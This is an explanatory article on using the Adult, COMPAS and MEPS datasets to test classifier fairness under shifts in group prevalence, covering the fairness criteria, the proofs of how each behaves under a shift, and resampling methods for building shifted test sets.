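# Adult, COMPAS and MEPS as tests of fairness under distribution shift: what each dataset records and where each fails

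## What do the three datasets record, and what does it mean to test fairness under a shift?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will not. Developers train it on past records, each with a label that gives the known outcome as yes (positive) or no (negative). Research on fair classification examines whether classifiers treat groups of people, such as women and men, differently, and how to correct those that do. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020) points out that most of the resulting methods assume that training data and later data come from the same population.

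That assumption can fail even when the classifier doesn't change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts patients' risk of a disease. Its developers trained it on 2019 data and adjusted it until its error rates were equal across demographic groups. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one group but not in another, so the model may no longer be fair.

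To test fairness under a shift, researchers need labeled data from before and after the change. Labels from after the change are often expensive or slow to arrive, so researchers use public datasets with known outcomes instead. They often use three US datasets, Adult (income), COMPAS (rearrest) and MEPS (use of health care).

### The three datasets

Adult has 48,842 records, each apparently describing one person through 14 attributes, including age, sex, race and native country. The label is positive if the person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the data to the 1994 annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the US government uses to estimate employment and unemployment. Many papers give the source less exactly, as the 1994 census. Ron Kohavi and Barry Becker published the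 table in 1996 through the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. The protected attribute, the characteristic by which researchers compare groups, is usually sex, which many papers call gender.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica checked the tool for racial bias. According to its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. The label is positive if the person was arrested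 again within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing do not count. Race, as the sheriff's office recorded it, is the usual protected attribute.

ProPublica wanted to audit the tool's scores, but fairness researchers mostly use the same records to train their own classifiers to predict the label from criminal history and demographic attributes. The number of records depends on the filter. ProPublica had a full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people, 6,172 of whom also had usable case information. Asiaee and Aryan worked with about 6,000 records, while *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a comparison of fairness methods on synthetic data, started from 5,050.

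The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) is run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) describes it as a nationally representative survey of health care use and spending. It collects data from individuals, health care professionals and employers. Biswas and Mukherjee took 33,400 records from the 2015 survey and 32,006 from the 2016 survey. Their label is positive if a person made at least ten trips for medical care, and their protected attribute is race, grouped as White or non-White.

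Researchers agree less on the label for MEPS than on the labels for Adult and COMPAS. Asiaee and Aryan moved the cutoff to the median number of trips. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), a study of how easily fairness measurements change under a shift, instead used whether a person's total medical spending in 2016 exceeded the median. It also compared men with women rather than racial groups. Two papers that report results on MEPS may therefore use different labels.

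| | Adult | COMPAS | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Members of US households | Defendants in Broward County, Florida | Participants in a national health survey |
| Collector | US Census Bureau | ProPublica, from public records | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality |
| Years | 1994 | Scores from 2013 and 2014, arrests to 2016 | Yearly; often 2015 and 2016 |
| Usual label | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years | Ten or more trips for medical care |
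| Usual protected attribute | Sex | Race | Race |
| Records | 48,842 | 6,172 or 7,214 | 33,400 (2015) and 32,006 (2016) |

All three datasets have known flaws, some in the labels and some in the samples.

### Three ways to measure fairness

The share of a group whose label is positive is its prevalence, or base rate. A classifier's own positive predictions may be more or less frequent than that, and researchers describe its behavior within a group by four rates:

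- The acceptance rate is the share of the whole group that the classifier marks positive.
- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that it marks positive.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it marks positive.
- The positive predictive value is the share of those marked positive who are in fact positive.

For example, ProPublica treated a medium or high score from the COMPAS tool as a prediction of reoffending. We can use its counts for the 7,214 defendants to calculate every rate for the two largest racial groups.

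| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Prevalence | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Acceptance rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

"Acceptance" fits a loan better than a risk score. Here it means that the tool flagged a person as a risk, so a high acceptance rate burdens the group.

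Demographic parity means that every group has the same acceptance rate, even if the true outcome is more common in some groups than in others. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a, where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. With the COMPAS scores, acceptance rates differ between groups by 24 percentage points.

Equalized odds means that true positive rates and false positive rates are both equal across groups. If Y is the label, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of a wrong prediction then doesn't depend on group. Asiaee and Aryan measure violations of equalized odds by adding the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates. For the COMPAS scores, the sum is about 41 percentage points.

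Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), is the same for every group a, so a positive prediction is equally reliable in each. The positive predictive values of the COMPAS scores differ by only about 4 percentage points between groups.

The same scores thus look nearly fair or very unfair depending on the criterion. Asiaee and Aryan cite 2017 proofs by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that the criteria are incompatible except in special cases, so better engineering would not remove the conflict. Anyone who tests fairness under a shift has to say which criterion they are testing, especially since a change in prevalence can disturb one criterion and leave another intact.

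### What counts as a shift

The source is the data a classifier learns from, and the target is the data it is then used or tested on. A distribution shift is any difference between the two that is not due to chance in sampling.

Biswas and Mukherjee study prior probability shift, also known as label shift. The prevalence, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of features X among positives and among negatives, P(X | Y), does not. In the hospital, more people have the disease, but the range of symptoms among the sick is the same as in 2019, and so is the range among the healthy. Asiaee and Aryan state the condition separately for each group A and call the result group-conditional prior probability shift. P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, while P(Y = 1 | A) may rise in one group and hold steady or fall in another. This version matters most for fairness, because economic or environmental changes rarely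 affect all groups equally.

Three other kinds of shift need separating from it:

- In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, as when a hospital begins to admit older patients.
- In demographic shift, the sizes of the groups change, while features and outcomes within each group stay as they were.
- In concept shift, the relation between features and label changes, as when a new form of the disease produces different symptoms.

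These types of shift overlap more than the list suggests. If a disease spreads, its symptoms also become more common, and a patient with a given symptom is more likely than before to have the disease. A prior shift therefore changes both the overall mix of features and the chance of a positive label given the features. It differs from other shifts in that the change in prevalence explains both effects, so anyone who knows a group's old and new prevalence can correct the old probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. There is no such general correction for a concept shift.

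Authors also use the names differently. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of methods, defines label shift as any change in the distribution of labels, and discusses it mainly as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. It calls a change in the correlation between label and protected attribute dependence shift. A prior shift that affects two groups unequally changes this correlation, so the same experiment could be called a prior shift or a dependence shift. The survey lists eleven methods for covariate shift alone but only one, by Biswas and Mukherjee, for label shift alone.

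To test fairness under a prior shift, researchers generally train a classifier on the source, often adjusting it to satisfy one of the criteria there. They then apply it to a target with different prevalences. Some methods may use the target's features before this step, but not its labels. Finally, the researchers use the target's labels to compute the gaps between groups, and compare them with the gaps on the source or with those of rival methods.

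The source of the target differs by dataset. Adult covers a single year, so Asiaee and Aryan created a shift by resampling it, drawing records separately from each combination of sex and income label to reach the prevalences they wanted. COMPAS and MEPS cover more than one year. Biswas and Mukherjee trained on defendants screened in Broward County in 2013 and tested on those screened in 2014. For MEPS, they trained on the 2015 survey and tested on the 2016 survey.

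### How the datasets became standard

None of the three datasets began as a benchmark for fair classification methods. The earliest fairness paper using Adult that Ding and colleagues could find is from 2009, by Toon Calders and colleagues, who chose the dataset partly because it contained sensitive attributes. A much-cited 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, on learning representations of data that satisfy demographic parity, then made Adult popular. COMPAS spread faster. ProPublica's investigation set off a dispute over what fairness should mean, and the reporters released their data. In 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* described the dataset as perhaps the most widely used in the field.

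Software then made the choice easier. AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM released in 2018, includes many fairness methods and data to try them on, and Microsoft's Fairlearn includes Adult among its few standard examples. MEPS seems to be used in this research largely because of the IBM toolkit. For example, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) used AI Fairness 360 to run its experiments on Adult, COMPAS and the 2015 and 2016 MEPS data, and cited as an advantage that such benchmarks need no further cleaning. The toolkit also affects how experiments are designed. Biswas and Mukherjee could have handled several protected attributes at once, but kept to one per dataset to match the toolkit's methods, which they were comparing with their own.

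Researchers keep using Adult and COMPAS because they have to compare new methods with older ones, whose published results are mostly on these two datasets. Hort and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, therefore advised researchers to include at least these two, while also reporting criticism of both. Among the 324 papers with experiments in their survey, 249 (77%) used Adult, 166 (51%) used COMPAS, and only 14 (4%) used MEPS. The papers used 2.7 datasets on average, which leaves little room for others after Adult and COMPAS.

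Other counts give the same order, though the shares depend on which papers each count covers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found 118 articles that used Adult and 81 that used COMPAS, and MEPS was not among the nine datasets that appeared in ten or more. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), Simson, Fabris and Kern counted 13 uses of Adult and 8 of COMPAS in the 2023 papers of two major conferences. Folktables, a newer collection of census data, had 10 uses and had not replaced Adult.

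The most recent count, from software engineering, is in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which reviewed 95 studies and found Adult in 48, COMPAS in 30 and MEPS in 17. MEPS is much more common there than in the wider literature, perhaps because software engineers rely more on the IBM toolkit. New work still starts with Adult and COMPAS. *FairSplit* (2026), which presents a method for removing group information from a model's internal representations, uses no other tabular datasets. In research on distribution shift, the 2024 survey of methods includes Adult and COMPAS in its table of common datasets but omits MEPS, even though MEPS is repeated every year and so would seem well suited to the subject.

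## How does a change in prevalence alter each fairness measure?

Under a group-conditional prior shift, some fairness measures stay the same and others change by an amount we can calculate in advance. Asiaee and Aryan worked this out for any fixed classifier, meaning one that uses the same rule and cutoffs on the target as on the source.

For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each contain 300 positives. A classifier marks 70% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in each group as positive. This gives 210 true positives and 140 false positives per group, so 60% of the 350 people marked positive are actually positive. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold. Prevalence then rises to 50% in group B and stays at 30% in group A.

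| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 78% |

After the shift, only equalized odds still holds.

### Equalized odds

A group's true positive rate depends only on its members who are actually positive. A group-conditional prior shift can change how many of them there are, but not the distribution of their features. A fixed classifier bases its predictions on those features, and perhaps on the group, so it marks the same share of them positive. The same reasoning applies to the negatives, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same on the source and the target for both labels and every group.

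A classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the source therefore satisfies it on the target, and any violation is equally large on both. Under a pure prior shift, the COMPAS scores' violation of about 41 percentage points would stay the same however much the rearrest rates changed.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the classifier must stay fixed. If developers retrain it, move its cutoffs or correct its predictions for the new prevalence, it will mark different people positive and its error rates can change. Second, the distribution of features must stay the same among positives and among negatives, which may not happen in real data. For instance, if a disease spreads mainly in a mild form, a model that relies on severe symptoms will miss a larger share of the sick, so its true positive rate will fall.

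Chen, Raab and colleagues had already used the second condition in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022). They calculated an upper bound on how unfair a classifier could become on any target within a given distance of the source. Their approach also covers other kinds of shift, but Asiaee and Aryan give an exact value rather than a bound.

Even when both conditions hold, the measured gap can move by chance. Suppose the true positive rate is 70% in both groups and a test set has 50 positives from each. The measured difference will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. With 5,000 positives from each, the typical error is below 1 point. A fall in prevalence leaves fewer positives, so the estimate becomes noisier even though the true gap is unchanged.

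This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the theorem. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, found that differences in true positive rates are more sensitive to the share of positives than differences in accuracy are. They listed every combination of correct and incorrect predictions for 56 people in two groups, treated all combinations as equally likely, and examined how the measures were distributed, rather than following one classifier through a shift. In their most unbalanced case, only two of the 56 people are positive. Their finding is a reason for caution with small samples and doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the underlying rates.

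### Demographic parity

A group's acceptance rate combines its true positives and its false positives. If π is the group's prevalence, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR).

Under a prior shift only the prevalence π changes, so the acceptance rate changes linearly with π, with slope TPR − FPR. In the example the slope is 0.5, so a 20-point rise in prevalence raises the acceptance rate by 10 points. The slope is steeper for classifiers that better separate positives from negatives, so their acceptance rates change more under the same shift. This change doesn't always increase unfairness, since it can bring two groups' unequal acceptance rates closer together.

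Suppose prevalence among White defendants in COMPAS rose from 39.4% to 51.4%, the level among Black defendants, and the error rates stayed fixed. By the formula, the tool would then flag 38.3% of White defendants instead of 34.8%, and the gap in flag rates between the two groups would shrink only from 24 to about 20 points. Most of the gap comes from the tool's higher true and false positive rates for Black defendants.

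In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models for either demographic parity or equalized odds on data with equal prevalence in both groups. They then applied the models to data with a growing difference in prevalence. For the demographic parity models, the gap in acceptance rates grew from 2 to 19 percentage points. For the equalized odds models, the gap in error rates stayed small (5 points before, 3 after), while the gap in acceptance rates grew from 1 to 32 points. Parikh and colleagues created the difference in prevalence by deleting positive records from one group, which leaves the distribution of features among the remaining positives almost unchanged. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence that real shifts follow it.

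### When can parity hold both before and after a shift?

Asiaee and Aryan also proved that, except in special cases, a fixed classifier can't satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences. The proof takes three steps, in which D is the slope TPR − FPR in each group, and π and π′ are the group's prevalence before and after the shift.

1. Parity before the shift means that FPR_A + π_A × D_A = FPR_B + π_B × D_B.
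2. Parity after the shift means that FPR_A + π′_A × D_A = FPR_B + π′_B × D_B.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (π′_A − π_A) × D_A = (π′_B − π_B) × D_B.

The last equation holds if both slopes are zero, which means the classifier is no better than chance in either group. Otherwise, the changes in prevalence must exactly offset any difference between the slopes. If the slopes are equal, prevalence must rise or fall by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If prevalence changes in only one group, the classifier must be no better than chance in that group.

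The theorem concerns exact parity, but developers usually accept a small gap. Asiaee and Aryan describe gaps under 5 points as within typical tolerance. With a slope of 0.5 in both groups, a classifier that starts at exact parity stays within that limit until the prevalences have moved 10 points apart. Developers can also restore parity after a shift by choosing new cutoffs, since the theorem applies only to an unchanged classifier.

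In a looser remark, Asiaee and Aryan write that demographic parity also survives if prevalence changes by the same proportion in every group. That is wrong in general, as a counterexample shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Prevalence before | 40% | 45% |
| Acceptance rate before | 38% | 38% |
| Prevalence after (multiplied by 1.5) | 60% | 67.5% |
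| Acceptance rate after | 52% | 47% |

Prevalence rises by 20 points in group A and 22.5 points in group B. With slopes of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, acceptance rises by 14 points in A and 9 points in B. Prevalence in group B would have to reach 80% to keep parity. Equal proportional changes preserve parity only if the two groups also have the same false positive rate. The error in the remark doesn't affect the theorem.

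### Predictive parity

By Bayes' rule,

positive predictive value = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Prevalence appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the positive predictive value, so the value follows a curve as prevalence changes. For the classifier in the first example, raising prevalence from 5% to 10% increases the predictive value from 16% to 28%, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases the value only from 97% to 99%. Asiaee and Aryan warn that small changes in prevalence can have large effects when prevalence is extreme. For the positive predictive value of any classifier better than chance, this is true only when positives are rare.

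The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of positives to negatives. The odds that an accepted person is in fact positive equal the group's odds before any prediction multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 3.5 in the example. At a prevalence of 30%, the group's odds are 3 to 7, and multiplying by 3.5 gives 3 to 2, or 60%. At a prevalence of 50%, the group's odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by 3.5 gives 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

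Asiaee and Aryan prove that predictive parity can hold both before and after a shift only in special cases, which they describe partly as a nonlinear constraint on the prevalences. The constraint is simpler in terms of odds. If parity holds before the shift, and the classifier makes some true and some false positives in each group, the odds must change by the same factor in both groups. For example, doubling the odds raises the prevalence from 20% to 33% in one group and from 50% to 67% in another. Equal changes in percentage points would generally break parity.

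### Why unequal prevalences set the criteria against each other

In the first example, all three criteria held while the groups' prevalences were equal, and two failed once the prevalences differed. The same conflict arises without any shift whenever the groups in a dataset have different prevalences.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this by rearranging the formula for predictive value (PPV):

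FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have different prevalences but the same predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. In the COMPAS data, the odds of rearrest are about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, so a tool with the same predictive value and true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio is 1.9 because the predictive values and true positive rates also differ between the groups.

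ProPublica criticized COMPAS's unequal error rates, and Northpointe, its developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's formula shows that both could be right about the numbers, but it doesn't show that the unequal error rates are harmless. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who are not rearrested, the average penalty then differs between groups in proportion to the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, the average penalty for Black defendants who are not rearrested would be higher than for their white counterparts by 21% of the range between minimum and maximum.

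Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group. Among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are in fact positive.
- Positives have the same average score in both groups.
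- Negatives have the same average score in both groups.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its prevalence, π. Let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y that of its positives. Then (1 − π) × x + π × y = π, so x = π / (1 − π) × (1 − y). The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the prevalences differ, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, so every positive scores 1 and every negative 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prevalences are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal prevalences or nearly perfect prediction.

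Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when prevalence differs between groups. If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their acceptance rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in prevalence. Both criteria can then hold only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is no better than chance.

When prevalence differs between groups, yes-or-no predictions can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but the classifier then finds a smaller share of the positives in the group with higher prevalence. Suppose it accepts 300 of 1,000 people in each group and is right about 240 of them. If one group has 300 positives and the other 400, it finds 80% of the positives in the first group but only 60% in the second. Calibrated probabilities cannot satisfy demographic parity in the sense of equal average scores, because each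 group's average score must equal its own prevalence.

Demographic parity also sets a minimum for the sum of two groups' error rates. A group's acceptance rate can't differ from its prevalence by more than its error rate, because any surplus or shortfall of accepted people consists of mistakes. If two groups have the same acceptance rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in their prevalence. Parikh and colleagues point out that all of this error may fall on one group. For COMPAS the limit is weak, since prevalence differs by 12 points and the tool's error rates of 36% and 33% add up to far more.

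Parikh and colleagues demonstrated the conflict in experiments on Adult and COMPAS. They deleted half of the positives from the lower-prevalence group, in both training and test data, and then trained models for different goals. Gaps between groups are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Goal of training | Acceptance rate gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy only | 40 | 28 | 18 |
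| Adult | Demographic parity | 4 | 40 | 49 |
| Adult | Equalized odds | 17 | 8 | 40 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy only | 21 | 15 | 23 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 2 | 11 | 33 |
| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 10 | 4 | 27 |

Training for demographic parity increased the violation of equalized odds on Adult but slightly reduced it on COMPAS. This is consistent with the proofs, which rule out fully meeting both criteria but allow a model that violates both to improve on both. Predictive parity worsened in all four cases.

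### Two measures designed for prior shifts

In *Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality*, Biswas and Mukherjee (2019) objected to a common version of demographic parity, based on US employment guidelines, in which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of another's. If two groups' true prevalences are 60% and 80%, their ratio is 0.75, so enforcing a minimum ratio of 0.8 could harm the group with the higher prevalence.

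They proposed proportional equality instead, which compares the ratio of acceptance rates with the ratio of true prevalences in the target:

PE = | π_A / π_B − acceptance rate_A / acceptance rate_B |.

The best value is zero, which a perfect classifier always reaches. A classifier scores well if it reproduces the relative difference between groups after the shift, rather than the difference in the training data. In the first example, PE is zero before the shift. After it, the ratio of prevalences is 0.60 and the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.78, so PE is 0.18. The classifier satisfies equalized odds throughout, but its false positives and missed positives make the groups look more alike than they are.

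PE also depends on which group comes first in the ratios. With group B first, the ratios are 1.67 and 1.29, and PE is 0.38 for the same predictions. In a synthetic test with prevalences of 20% and 80%, Biswas and Mukherjee recorded a PE of 0.14 in one order and 1.43 in the other. PE is undefined if the classifier accepts nobody in the group whose rate is the denominator, which happened with one of the methods they tried on MEPS. Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences to ratios partly for this reason.

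A ratio also does not show the overall level of acceptance. For the 2014 COMPAS data, Biswas and Mukherjee used similar prevalences for the two groups, 64% for White and 71% for Black defendants. One existing fairness method had the lowest PE of the methods they compared, 0.056, although it wrongly flagged more than 90% of the people in each group who were not rearrested.

Their second measure, prevalence difference, can detect this kind of failure. It is the absolute difference between a group's prevalence and its acceptance rate, calculated separately for each group:

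PD = | π − acceptance rate |.

A classifier that flags everyone in the 2014 data has a PE of about 0.1, but its prevalence difference (PD) is 0.36 for White defendants and 0.29 for Black defendants. Biswas and Mukherjee proved that PD equals the difference between the numbers of false negatives and false positives, divided by the size of the group. High accuracy therefore guarantees a low PD, so developers don't have to make worse predictions for one group to match another.

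A low PD doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. It also doesn't show the direction of an error. In the first example, PD is 0.05 in both groups before and after the shift, so it doesn't reflect that after the shift the classifier's acceptance rate is 5 percentage points too high in group A and 5 points too low in group B.

Neither PE nor PD measures whether the classifier accepts the right people. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of group A and 50% of group B, chosen at random within each group. These rates equal the true prevalences after the shift, so PE and PD are both zero. The classifier's true and false positive rates are both 30% for group A and both 50% for group B.

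## How is a prior shift constructed from a fixed dataset?

Researchers create a prior shift by controlling which records go into the target. They usually use stratified resampling, which draws separately from each combination of group and label. Two groups and a yes-or-no label give four combinations, or cells. In Adult, these are women with incomes above $50,000, women with lower incomes, and the same two cells for men.

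The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the records at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Divide each part into the four cells.
3. Choose a target prevalence for each group.
4. Draw records at random from the cells of the test part until each group has its target prevalence.
5. Train a classifier on the training part, apply it to both the original test part and the resampled one, and compare the gaps between groups.

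Within each group, only the ratio of positives to negatives changes. Because the draw within a cell is random, the distribution of features among, say, high-earning women changes only by chance. Researchers can also resample the cells of the training set, which shifts the source instead of the target. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, a 2020 paper on estimating the share of positive and negative tweets, describes both versions.

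### Why the split comes first

To raise the share of high earners among the 16,192 women in Adult to 15% without reducing the number of women, a researcher needs 2,429 high-earning women. Adult has only 1,769, so some must appear more than once. If the researcher draws them with replacement from the whole dataset and only then sets aside 30% for testing, about 62% of the high-earning women in the test part will also have a copy in the training part. In general, this share is about 1 − e^(−0.7r), where r is the number of draws divided by the number of distinct records being sampled.

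A classifier that has partly memorized its training data will do too well on these copies, and the distortion can differ between groups. With target prevalences of 8% for women and 45% for men, about 40% of the high-earning women in the test set would have a copy in the training set, compared with 65% of the high-earning men. The measured true positive rate would then probably be more inflated for men, which could create a gap between the groups or hide one.

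Drawing without replacement prevents copies within a draw, but a person can still appear in both source and target if the researcher draws them separately from the same dataset. Splitting the dataset first prevents both problems. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) uses three separate pools for training, tuning and the final test.

### Adult as an example

Adult's 48,842 records fall into these cells:

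| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,769 | 9,918 |
| Income of $50,000 or less | 14,423 | 22,732 |
| Total | 16,192 | 32,650 |
| Prevalence | 10.9% | 30.4% |

Asiaee and Aryan resampled Adult to three pairs of target prevalences. In the first, prevalence rises to 15% among women and 40% among men. In the second, the two prevalences are closer together, at 20% and 25%, and in the third they are further apart, at 8% and 45%. They do not report how many records they drew or whether they drew with replacement.

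If nobody may appear twice, a researcher can raise prevalence only by leaving out negatives and lower it only by leaving out positives. For a group with P positives and N negatives, the largest possible sample at prevalence π is the smaller of P / π and N / (1 − π). For women at 15%, P / π is smaller, so the maximum is 1,769 / 0.15, or about 11,793 women, with all 1,769 high earners and 10,024 of the others. For men at 40%, the maximum is 9,918 / 0.40, or 24,795.

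| Target prevalence (women, men) | Women kept | Men kept | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 40% | 11,793 | 24,795 | 36,588 |
| 20%, 25% | 8,845 | 30,309 | 39,154 |
| 8%, 45% | 15,677 | 22,040 | 37,717 |

The three pairs keep roughly 75% to 80% of the records. More extreme targets discard many more. At a prevalence of 50%, only 3,538 women remain, and at 90% only 1,965.

These figures are for the whole dataset, but the target is drawn only from the test split. If that split holds 30% of each cell, it contains about 531 high-earning women and 2,975 high-earning men. With target prevalences of 15% for women and 40% for men, the target has about 3,540 women and 7,437 men. If the true positive rate is 70% in both groups, the measured rate will typically be off by 2.0 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, and the measured gap between them will typically be off by 2.2 points. Adult is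 large enough to detect a gap of 5 points or more, but not a gap of 1 or 2 points.

### How small cells limit COMPAS

COMPAS has far fewer records. ProPublica's file overstates the number of people rearrested within two years. Correcting that error leaves about 640 white defendants who were rearrested and about 1,490 who were not. A test set with 30% of each group has about 192 who were rearrested and 447 who were not.

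To reach a prevalence of 60% without drawing anyone twice, a researcher would keep all 192 positives and only 128 negatives. At 80%, the researcher could keep only 48 negatives. If the false positive rate is 30%, a measurement on 48 people will typically be off by 6.6 points, which is more than the 5-point gap that developers often tolerate. The true positive rate would still be measured on 192 people, with a typical error of 3.3 points if the rate is 70%. A larger test set would reduce these errors but leave fewer records for training.

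### Drawing with replacement, or weighting

Drawing with replacement removes the limit on sample size. A researcher can draw 5,000 positives from a cell of 192, but this does not add information. If n is the number of draws, m the size of the cell and p the true rate, the variance of the measured rate is about p(1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n). The 1/m term reflects which people happened to be in the cell, and more draws do not reduce it.

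For a true positive rate of 70%, 5,000 draws from 192 people give a typical error of 3.4 points. A researcher who treats the draws as 5,000 different people would calculate 0.6 points. Drawing only 192 times with replacement raises the typical error to 4.7 points, from 3.3 when each person is used once, because some people appear repeatedly and others not at all.

Drawing with replacement is useful for estimating uncertainty. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) drew its shifted test sets without replacement, but calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, redrawing from the data 1,000 times with replacement while keeping the size and the share of positives fixed.

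Biswas and Mukherjee drew with replacement as part of their method for making fair predictions. For each group, they created ten training sets of the group's original size, with prevalences from 5% to 95%, and trained a classifier on each. The method then uses the classifier that best fits the target's estimated prevalence. Their 2013 COMPAS data had about 1,724 white defendants, of whom about 564 were positive. The set with 95% prevalence needed about 1,638 positives, so each real positive was drawn nearly three times on average, while only about 86 draws came from the negatives.

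Researchers can also weight the records instead of sampling them. Each positive gets a weight equal to the group's target prevalence divided by its original prevalence, and each negative gets the group's target share of negatives divided by its original share. In Adult, the weights for positives and negatives are 1.37 and 0.95 for women at a target prevalence of 15%, and 1.32 and 0.86 for men at 40%.

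Weighting keeps every record and adds no randomness. In the COMPAS example with a prevalence of 80%, the false positive rate would be computed from all 447 negatives instead of 48, and its typical error would fall from 6.6 to 2.2 points. All members of a cell have the same weight, so the true and false positive rates are the same as in the original test part. The acceptance formula then gives the weighted acceptance rate from these rates and the target prevalence. For a fixed classifier, a resampled target therefore gives the same result as the formula, plus sampling noise.

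Methods that estimate the target's prevalence from unlabeled records still have to be tested on actual samples, because their errors depend partly on each sample's size and composition.

### One target or many

The most systematic use of resampling comes from research on quantification, the task of estimating the prevalence of a class in an unlabeled sample. The standard test is the artificial prevalence protocol, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) traces to a 2005 paper by George Forman. Researchers draw many samples at each of a series of prevalences, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, rather than choosing one target. *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) lists the four choices to make: the pool of records, the sample size, the number of samples per prevalence, and the grid of prevalences.

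González and colleagues applied the protocol to Amazon product reviews, with 11 prevalences for training and 11 for testing. They drew 50 test samples for each combination and repeated everything ten times, which gave 60,500 test samples per method. Testing many combinations showed how quickly the error of simple methods grows with the shift, which a single target would not have shown. When they estimated prevalence by counting a classifier's positive predictions, the average error was 3.5 percentage points without a shift, about 17 points when prevalence changed by 50 points, and 74 points at the largest shift.

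Fairness tests need a two-dimensional grid, because prevalence can change separately in each group. Biswas and Mukherjee used one for their synthetic data, with nine prevalences per group, giving 81 targets. Applied to Adult, the same grid would include 36 targets in which high incomes are more common among women than among men. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* reports that critics of the protocol object to such implausible prevalences. Extreme targets can still expose a method's weaknesses, but an average over the whole grid gives them as much weight as likely ones. Reporting the results for each target separately is more informative.

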